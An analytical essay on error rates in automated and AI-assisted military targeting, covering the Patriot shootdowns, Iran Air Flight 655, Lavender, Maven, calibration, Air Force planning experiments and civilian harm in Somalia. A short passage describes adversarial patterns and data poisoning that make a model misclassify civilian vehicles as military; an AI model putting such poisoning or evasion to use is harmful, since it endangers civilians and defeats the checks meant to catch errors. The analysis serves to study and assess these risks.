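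The best-documented malfunction was an error in arithmetic. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), by the auditors who work for Congress, traces the failure to the computer's clock. The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started up and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut them off. The tiny shortfall grew with the count:

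timing error ≈ 0.000000095 seconds × tenths of a second since start-up

The battery had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was about a third of a second out. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. Patriot's designers had not expected it to run that long without a break. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown the army that accuracy fell after eight hours. The army had corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran a day after the attack.

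### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of an RAF board of inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system's identification query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

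The Patriot computer had not malfunctioned. It recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its programmers had set broad criteria to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had waited, because the flight path was changing.

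A malfunction on the aircraft did contribute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see which aircraft were flying where across the wider area. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

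ARI, an American advocacy group, wrote in April 2026 that the operator had less than ten seconds. The RAF board's estimate of about one minute is more reliable because the board had the flight recorder and the witnesses' statements.

After this, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how the safeguard failed less than two weeks later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the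 interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence in that campaign a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With about 60 batteries monitoring the airspace, there may have been millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

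The error rate on this record depends heavily on whether the shootdowns are divided by sorties flown or by targets fired on. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, the rate a pilot would want when deciding whether to fly that night. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), and two of those were friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 percent, which would be more useful to a battery commander looking at a symbol on the screen. The system's precision, the share of things it treated as targets that really were targets, was 82 percent. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise treats the shootdowns as false positives, things wrongly identified as targets, which became more likely once the coalition controlled the air.

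Patriot's automatic mode came from a setting where that problem hardly arose. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that its logic derived from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war a false alarm matters much less than a miss. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 war, when the mode appeared to work against Scuds. Crews then trained mainly against ballistic missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the army conceded that some of the skills crews needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

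### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data and the buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could check the crew's beliefs against the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences between what the crew believed and what the system recorded.

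| | Aegis data | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when the missiles struck | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots and rising |
| Identification reply | Only a code of the type that any aircraft can send | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
| Course | Inside its airway, a few miles off the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

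The misidentification began when an operator selected the airliner on a screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The on-screen marker followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the range gate, which set the area from which the equipment accepted replies, stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query. The operator saw a military code, attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14.

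The investigators never fully explained the reports of falling altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that an operator who was sure a fighter was attacking may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, an effect called "scenario fulfillment." The operator may instead have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The air-warfare officer beside him had the correct figure on a console but passed on the report without checking it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and turning hard at 30 knots. The 7,800-foot figure was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell into the sea.

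The US government at first repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the public the plane was fast, diving and outside its normal air corridor.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They were naval officers judging their own service, but the recordings support them on this point. Their superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted it was decisive. He still recommended redesigning the displays so that vital data stood out.

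Ding (2024) traces both this accident and the Patriot shootdowns to software design decisions made years or decades earlier, in a procurement system that gives the eventual users little say. This explanation is persuasive about the big screens and the range gate, but less persuasive about the officer who had the right number in front of him.

In *Trust in the Machine*, US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) argues that American policy overrates human judgement compared with machine performance, especially when time is short. Flight 655 supports this view, but the Tornado shootdown does not. There the operators trusted a wrong classification, so no general rule about whether to trust the machine would have prevented both incidents.

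### What testing can and cannot catch

Hand-written rules are comparatively easy to test. The Phalanx gun's criterion uses a handful of physical measurements, so engineers can test the possible values in a simulator, concentrating on those just inside and just outside each limit, and then fly target drones at the gun to check the simulator's results. A narrower target profile requires fewer test cases. After each software change, engineers can repeat the old tests to see whether the change has broken anything, a practice called regression testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, records that the user test of one Patriot update began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. DOT&E also says that evaluating a whole battalion requires simulators that connect to the real equipment and can load it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly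 aircraft.

Such tests mostly compare software with its specification, and the software that misclassified the Tornado met its specification. Someone also needed to check whether criteria written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world suited Kuwait. Tests also do not help if nobody acts on the results. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

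Combinations of faults are also hard to test. The Tornado might have survived if only one thing had gone wrong, whether the faulty transponder, the missing code or the missing radio equipment. Ten such yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and no army will stage them all with real crews. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

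In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogue 28 air defence systems and argue that operators have gone from actively controlling them to passively supervising them. However, the cases they examine in detail are all failures, so they can show how such systems go wrong but not how often.

Newer incidents also need careful handling because their causes may not yet be settled. On 2 March 2026, during the war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* named a Patriot missile as the likely cause, although it mentioned a report that blamed a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that investigators suspected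 at least one Kuwaiti fighter and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The investigation was still open then. If a pilot fired, the incident is not evidence about automatic batteries or AI.

### What changes with trained models

Patriot performed badly when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so older systems could also be poorly matched to their surroundings. Such a mismatch is harder to foresee with a trained model. Patriot's engineers could have listed the flight profiles that their criteria covered and compared them with a Tornado's. A neural network has no such list, so developers have to test it, and the results hold only for conditions like those they tested.

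ARI reports that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans used Maven to monitor the movement of refugees, but its vision models had been trained on imagery of the Middle East and Afghanistan and were of little use. The programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The account comes from an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, and ARI gives no figures for how far performance fell.

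Such errors can also go unnoticed. A recognition model will score even a kind of scene that was missing from its training data, and the score may be high. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI can fail in ways that users can hardly predict or notice, sometimes until it has done serious harm. Users do catch some errors. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when a change in the weather made Maven's recognition worse, and an analyst who sees a yellow box around a shed can often tell that it is a shed. ARI therefore goes too far when it claims at one point that neither the operator nor the system can flag these errors as they happen. The claim is more convincing for software like Lavender, if its output is just a name and a score, because a user can't spot a mistake by looking at a name.

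Militaries have used decoys against homing weapons for as long as those weapons have existed. Pilots drop flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles, and ships tow noisemakers to draw off torpedoes. Trained models can also misclassify objects because of changes that a person would barely notice. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting tape on the stop sign in a particular pattern. An enemy with access to the training data could also plant misleading examples in it, which is known as data poisoning, and cause the model to classify certain civilian vehicles as military ones. The model would still pass its tests if the test images came from the same corrupted collection. The cases that ARI cites are research demonstrations, not attacks on targeting systems in a war.

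Updates to AI systems are riskier too. An engineer who tightens Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles knows which classifications the change can affect. Retraining a model on Ukrainian imagery may alter millions of parameters at once, so the model could improve on Ukrainian villages and get worse on Iraqi ones. Developers can run regression tests, but these cover only the images in the test set. They also have less time, since Maven's update cycle is 90 days, while the user test of that one Patriot update took about eight months. But a force that updates its software every three months can also correct mistakes sooner.

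Nomination software also depends on data that other people and systems have collected. Phalanx itself measures the speed of an incoming missile, and the measurement is a fraction of a second old when the gun fires. A program that proposes people or buildings as targets may rely on phone records, intercepted messages and files that are months or years old. If a suspect gives his phone to his brother, or a barracks becomes a clinic and nobody corrects the entry, the program can process every record properly and still propose the wrong target. Testing the software alone would not reveal the fault, because it is in the records.

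### Comparing test results

A trial of a gun or a seeker has a physical outcome, since the target drone either comes down or does not. The testers also know what the target was and can repeat the shot. Combat results are less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that Patriot became famous in 1991 for destroying Scuds, but that congressional and independent analysts later concluded it might have missed every one.

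Image recognition is harder to judge. People can establish whether an object in a picture is a truck, if necessary by going to look, so developers can count a model's errors on a set of labelled images. But the result depends on which images they choose and on how common the targets are. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of real targets and 1 percent of everything else. If half the objects in the test are targets, 99 percent of its flags are correct. If one object in 1,000 is a target, which is closer to what a drone sees over a city, the figure is about 9 percent:

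precision = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The detector is the same in both cases, and only its surroundings have changed, as Patriot's had over Iraq.

Software that scores people, as Lavender does in Abraham's account, cannot be tested on a range. A developer would check its scores against files from the same intelligence services that supplied the training examples, so a good result would show only that the software agrees with the analysts. Any accuracy figures for such systems have this weakness. They also cover only the nomination of a target, before anyone has reviewed it, whereas a live-fire trial of a gun covers everything from detection to impact.

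It therefore makes sense to compare systems that do the same job. Testers could send a drone with a trained model and a missile with an older seeker against the same vehicles and decoys, in the same weather, and count how often each hit the wrong thing. Reliability percentages for Phalanx and Lavender would measure different things, so comparing them would not show which system was more dangerous.

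### Certification and the developers' own doubts

ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard document listing its assessments, representative training data, known ways of failing and appropriate uses. At a minimum, the seller would have to name the environment in which the system is supposed to work, without which a claim of reliability is meaningless. But developers may retrain a model several times before soldiers use it, so the certificate would need renewing after every significant update. Hawley makes a related complaint about the Pentagon's usual practice of fixing detailed requirements at the start and then moving in one direction through development, testing and use. Patriot went through a great deal of official testing, but its automatic mode was still suited to a different war from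 the one in which it was used.

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for using its model Claude. During the dispute, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence.

Amodei was talking about large general-purpose models. His remark provides little evidence about the small recognition models that steer some drones in Ukraine, which do a much narrower job and are therefore easier to test. It was also a general judgement rather than a test result. It still deserves some weight, because a company that sells AI to the military has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

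Anthropic did not object to the armed forces using Claude for decision support. That position depends on people catching the errors that make the model unfit to choose and attack targets by itself. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to catch their system's error. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes, and he ordered an airliner shot down even though he had a trained staff and the ship's computer showed the correct altitude.

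## What is known about error rates in AI-assisted targeting

Little public data exists on how often AI targeting software is wrong, and the available figures measure different things. Two "error rates" for the same system can differ by a factor of twenty or more.

Take an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of them fighters. A system scores everyone. It flags 90 percent of the fighters, which is 27,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 970,000, which is 9,700 people. Its precision is:

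27,000 ÷ (27,000 + 9,700) ≈ 74%

About one in four people on the list are civilians, even though the system wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred. Its makers could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98.7 percent of adults correctly, but that figure is nearly useless because a system that flagged nobody would classify 97 percent correctly.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
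|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | What share of civilians does the system flag? | 1% |
| Precision | What share of the people it flags are fighters? | 74% |
| Miss rate | What share of the fighters does it fail to flag? | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | What share of all adults does it classify correctly? | 98.7% |
| Civilians harmed per strike | How many civilians does an average strike kill or injure? | Depends on the strikes, not only on the list |

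Suppose a newspaper reports that a system like this has a "10 percent error rate". If that is the share of fighters the system misses, the list is the one above. If it is the share of names on the list that are wrong, the list contains only 3,000 civilians alongside the 27,000 fighters. If it is the share of all civilians that the system flags, the list contains 97,000 civilians, and more than three in four names are wrong.

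Human review also affects precision. If reviewers rejected 80 percent of the civilians the software had flagged and 5 percent of the fighters, precision would rise from 74 to 93 percent. If they approved everyone, it would stay at 74 percent. An error rate for the software alone is therefore not a rate of wrongful strikes. Precision also doesn't determine how many civilians die, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter may also kill his family.

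### Lavender's 10 percent

The most widely repeated figure is that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, wrongly identifies one person in ten. It comes from the early hand check that Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine. His sources said staff found about 90 percent of the sample correct. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, recounts the magazine's report that the army considered a 10 percent misidentification rate tolerable.

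The staff sampled only names that the system had already flagged, so the figure measures precision, not how many militants Lavender missed. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, puts the list at 37,000 people at one stage. If one name in ten was wrong throughout, 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

There are several reasons not to rely on that number. Nobody has published the exact size of the sample, and in a sample of 300, a 10 percent result would be compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 14 percent. The threshold score also changed during the war. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the added names were probably wrong more often than the ones staff had checked. The checkers also presumably relied on the intelligence services' own files, including the errors in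 them.

Reviews of completed strikes might have exposed such errors, but +972 also reported that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Sylvia found no indication that anyone was correcting the model while it was in use.

If the Israeli military is right that it does not use AI to identify militants, the 10 percent figure is not the error rate of an AI system that picks targets. RUSI's commentary sensibly replies that analysts would still need to know how reliable the software's correlations are. Sylvia accepts, though, that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the systems. The military also argues that AI makes its targeting more precise, as the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes, but it does not appear to have released its own error rate.

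Misidentification may not have been the main danger to civilians. According to the +972 reporting, commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking militant. With an error rate of 10 percent, 100 such strikes would target ten wrong men. If the strikes killed an average of one bystander each, far below the reported limit, 100 bystanders would die. Halving the error rate would spare five of the wrongly listed men, while a stricter limit on bystander deaths could spare many more people without any change to the software.

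### Maven's 60 percent

The usual comparison between the American system Maven and human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. Air Force Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

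The test measured object recognition in imagery, a step that comes before anyone chooses a target, so the result does not mean that 40 percent of Maven-assisted strikes hit the wrong thing. The accounts omit how many images the testers used, which objects were in them and how long the analysts had. The result probably means that the software recognised six out of ten vehicles, but a program could do that with very few false alarms or with hundreds.

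Accounts also differ on where Maven performs poorly. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Maven was trained largely on desert scenes and its success rate drops elsewhere. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert, such as that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. Both may be right about different versions of the software, or a single remark may have changed as journalists retold it.

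What an army would most like to know is how well analysts do with Maven, and the two percentages cannot answer that. If the software misses 40 percent of vehicles, the analysts miss 16 percent, and the misses have nothing to do with each other, only about 6 percent escape both:

0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 0.06

In practice, the software and the analysts will miss some of the same objects, because a tank under a camouflage net is hard for either to see. The benefit also depends on analysts searching the whole picture. If they look only at the yellow boxes, they cannot find the 40 percent that the software failed to box, and the team does worse than the analysts would have done alone. The software may still be worth using, because there is far more video than analysts can watch. According to the Modern War Institute (2026) at the West Point military academy, algorithms can exceed people at finding objects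 on a large scale, but not necessarily in accuracy.

These percentages are almost three years old, and at one update every 90 days, the corps has had time for about ten updates since. Older results were worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the book also says that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 percent. Almost two years into the programme, an American general told Weisgerber that the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people (*The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet*).

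Maven has very probably improved, but these figures don't establish a trend, because "wrong more than half the time" refers to precision, while the 60 percent seems to refer to missed objects. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure of either kind.

Even a system that recognised every object correctly would not settle the harder question of whether to attack. Kraus recounts that during an early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

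The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost his right arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The object recognition was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people in it as a threat, and no published accuracy figure for Maven includes mistakes of that kind.

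### Camouflage and false confidence

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic target recognition, when tried in Ukraine, captured "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets were all camouflaged. He thought it would do well in a massive offensive, when vehicles are out in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, without a sample size, and it covers missed targets, not civilians mistaken for soldiers. But Matviyuk sells drones with automatic targeting, so he has little reason to understate how well it works.

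All the Ukrainian drone companies that one journalist interviewed left the final decision to strike to an operator. But the Ukrainian drones that attacked near Bakhmut did so without an operator making that decision. A count of their mistakes would be more informative than any developer's estimate, but no such count seems to be public.

A low hit rate is more tolerable if the software displays low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This requires good calibration, meaning a close match between the confidence a system displays and how often it is right. Of 100 objects that a well-calibrated system labels with 90 percent confidence, about 90 are labeled correctly.

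*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, describes the failure of an experimental US Air Force targeting program. Its developers first fed it the output of one sensor, which viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile obliquely, and then that of another, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but confident it was right 90 percent of the time. It is unclear from his wording whether 90 percent was its average confidence or how often it was confident, but either way users could not have relied on its confidence.

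Simpson blamed the training data. More of the right data would help, but armed forces often have many pictures from one angle and few from any other, and they cannot control how China or Russia positions its missiles. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems because it is five years old and involved a deliberate change of sensor. It does show that confidence can stay high while accuracy falls sharply. An analyst shown a confidence of 25 percent would have checked much more carefully than one shown 90 percent.

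Calibration can also fail when the sensor and the angle stay the same. Suppose developers train a model on images half of which show a missile launcher, and its 90 percent means what it should. In odds, that is 9 to 1. Now a soldier uses the model in an area where only one object in 100 is a launcher, so that the odds before looking are 1 to 99. The same image then supports much weaker odds:

9/1 × 1/99 = 1/11, or about 8%

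Unless someone corrects for the change, the screen still shows 90 percent. Lavender's scores from 1 to 100 pose the same problem because they look like percentages. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether nine in ten people who scored 90 were militants.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most favourable recent results for AI come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams built planning tools in about two weeks and compared them with human crews. The experiments tested planning, not the ability to find targets. In the second, for instance, the tools had to choose the best available weapon against a target that someone had already identified.

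After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had sped up planning without making more mistakes than people. For the second, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) rated the software's accuracy on par with human performance. It mentioned one case where 70 percent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

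Both accounts can be true if the human crews also made many errors, as they did in the third experiment. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own article, reports that 97 percent of the plans from the best AI tools were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made.

That gap is large, but seven teams took part, and the 97 percent is the best machine's score, while the 48 percent is for typical human performance. A fair comparison would set the average tool against typical crews, or the best tool against the best crew. The article does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were, and one of the American participants described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions". Weather, which had caused the tools problems in the second experiment, was only partly included in the third because the simulation could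 not handle it properly. The organisers announced closed airfields and delays manually instead.

A lower error rate can still leave more bad plans to sort through. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 97 percent of 6,000 were valid, 180 would be bad. Claude reported that a crew made three plans every 16 minutes, or about 11 an hour. At the human error rate from the third experiment, five or six of those would be bad. The commander needs only one good plan per problem, so a bad plan matters only if somebody picks it, which might happen when its errors are subtle.

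The Air Force has continued the series in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions in a related July experiment. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the September event measured operators' workload and tested a way of buying software, but gives no accuracy figure.

In a real operation, planning software would depend on the programs that found the target. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes military AI as a chain of algorithms in which each builds on the flaws of the one before. Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time, a program that locates the target is right 90 percent of the time, and a planner reaches the 97 percent of the best DASH tools. If the errors are independent, all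 three are right in about 79 percent of cases:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.79

The first two numbers are invented, and people can catch mistakes between steps. But if a building has been wrongly identified, even a 97 percent valid plan for bombing it targets the wrong building.

Large language models, which the Pentagon has added to Maven, are even harder to assess. Khlaaf has written that generative AI makes up outputs and is often 50 percent accurate. That is a general criticism, not the result of a targeting test, and a single percentage means little for a technology with so many uses. No test of how well these models rank or interpret targets seems to be public.

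### Somalia before and after Maven

Measuring civilian harm per strike avoids some of these problems because it is based on what happened on the ground. In November 2026, Namir Shabibi published a study of Somalia as part of a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there, according to Manson, with the two years after. The counts are from Airwars, as reported by Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

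| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

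The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is not firm evidence either. With numbers this small, by a standard significance test, a gap this wide would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the rule that strikes there required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. The White House would not confirm this. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors.

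The timing suggests that Maven was not the main cause of the increase in strikes. Airwars noted in 2017 that 30 of that year's 32 strikes in Somalia had come since July. That is about five a month before Maven arrived, compared with about six a month in the two years afterwards. The US military counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If the 2017 strikes were concentrated in the second half of the year, the pace dropped in 2018, although the military had already counted another 28 strikes when the article was published.

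Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They came to use it only over time, with a contractor's help. Some strikes in the "after" group may therefore have involved no more AI than those in the "before" group.

The casualty counts are disputed. US Africa Command, which carried out the strikes, accused the armed group al-Shabaab of forcing residents to make false claims about civilian deaths. But experts told The Intercept that the looser targeting standards might lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

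The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused civilian deaths. The subtitle of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) correctly makes a narrower point, that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the looser rules would also have hidden any modest benefit, so the Somalia numbers are only weak evidence against those claims. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the company has the same difficulty showing that.

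A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but this requires a record of which strikes used AI. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted responsibility for an unintended civilian death. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first answered that there was no indication of its use, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Without that information, neither the military nor anyone else can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes.

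### Mistakes without AI

People make these mistakes too, so judging the software requires comparing its error rate with theirs. The Somalia study incidentally provides a human error rate from before Maven, when civilians reportedly came to harm in about one strike in seven. On the test images, analysts failed to identify about one object in six. These figures measure different things, but they show that human targeting is not close to faultless.

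In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) describe three American strikes that officials called mistakes or accidents. In 2015, the military bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. In 2019, it killed dozens of women and children while supporting partner forces against the Islamic State. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. The hospital strike happened two years before Maven existed, and Kraus reports that Maven did not assist the Kabul strike. The 2019 strike is harder to attribute to human error alone, because American forces were by then using Maven against the Islamic State.

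The causes of human targeting errors are better documented than their frequency. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify the mechanisms that led to civilian harm. In one case, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong place and attacked a location where there were civilians and friendly forces. This kind of study can show which errors software might help with, for instance by warning a pilot that the coordinates do not match the description, but it does not count the strikes that went right, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

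AI can make more errors than people. Maven recognised 60 percent of objects in tests where analysts recognised 84 percent, and the Air Force program was right a quarter of the time. One supporter on the Maven team, who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011, still told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human." That may hold for particular tasks, such as watching the edges of a video for hours without getting tired.

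Another team member blamed the deaths in Kabul on Google's reluctance to work on Maven, arguing that the ten civilians would have lived if AI had reached the drone cameras sooner. A model that spotted a child near the target might have prevented the strike, but the crew could not have learned from correct labels for a car and a man whether he was an aid worker. A Lawfare article about a later American strike, on an Iranian school in 2026, argued that the problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it.

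## Explainability and what operators can know about a target choice

An officer who wants to catch a wrong target before a strike has to find out what the proposal rests on. Calls for "explainable" AI in targeting run together three questions, and a system may answer one well and another badly:

- How does the system turn information into targets in general?
- Why did it pick this target?
- Where did the underlying data come from, and how old are they?

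| System | How does it work in general? | Why this target? | Where do the data come from, and how old are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | It steers towards a heat source by a fixed rule | The source was in the seeker's view when the pilot fired, unless a flare or another hot object took its place | The missile's own detector, a fraction of a second ago |
| Phalanx | It compares an object's motion with set limits | The object was closing, could reach the ship and flew at a speed within the limits | The gun's own radars, a fraction of a second ago, though the crew may have set the limits hours earlier |
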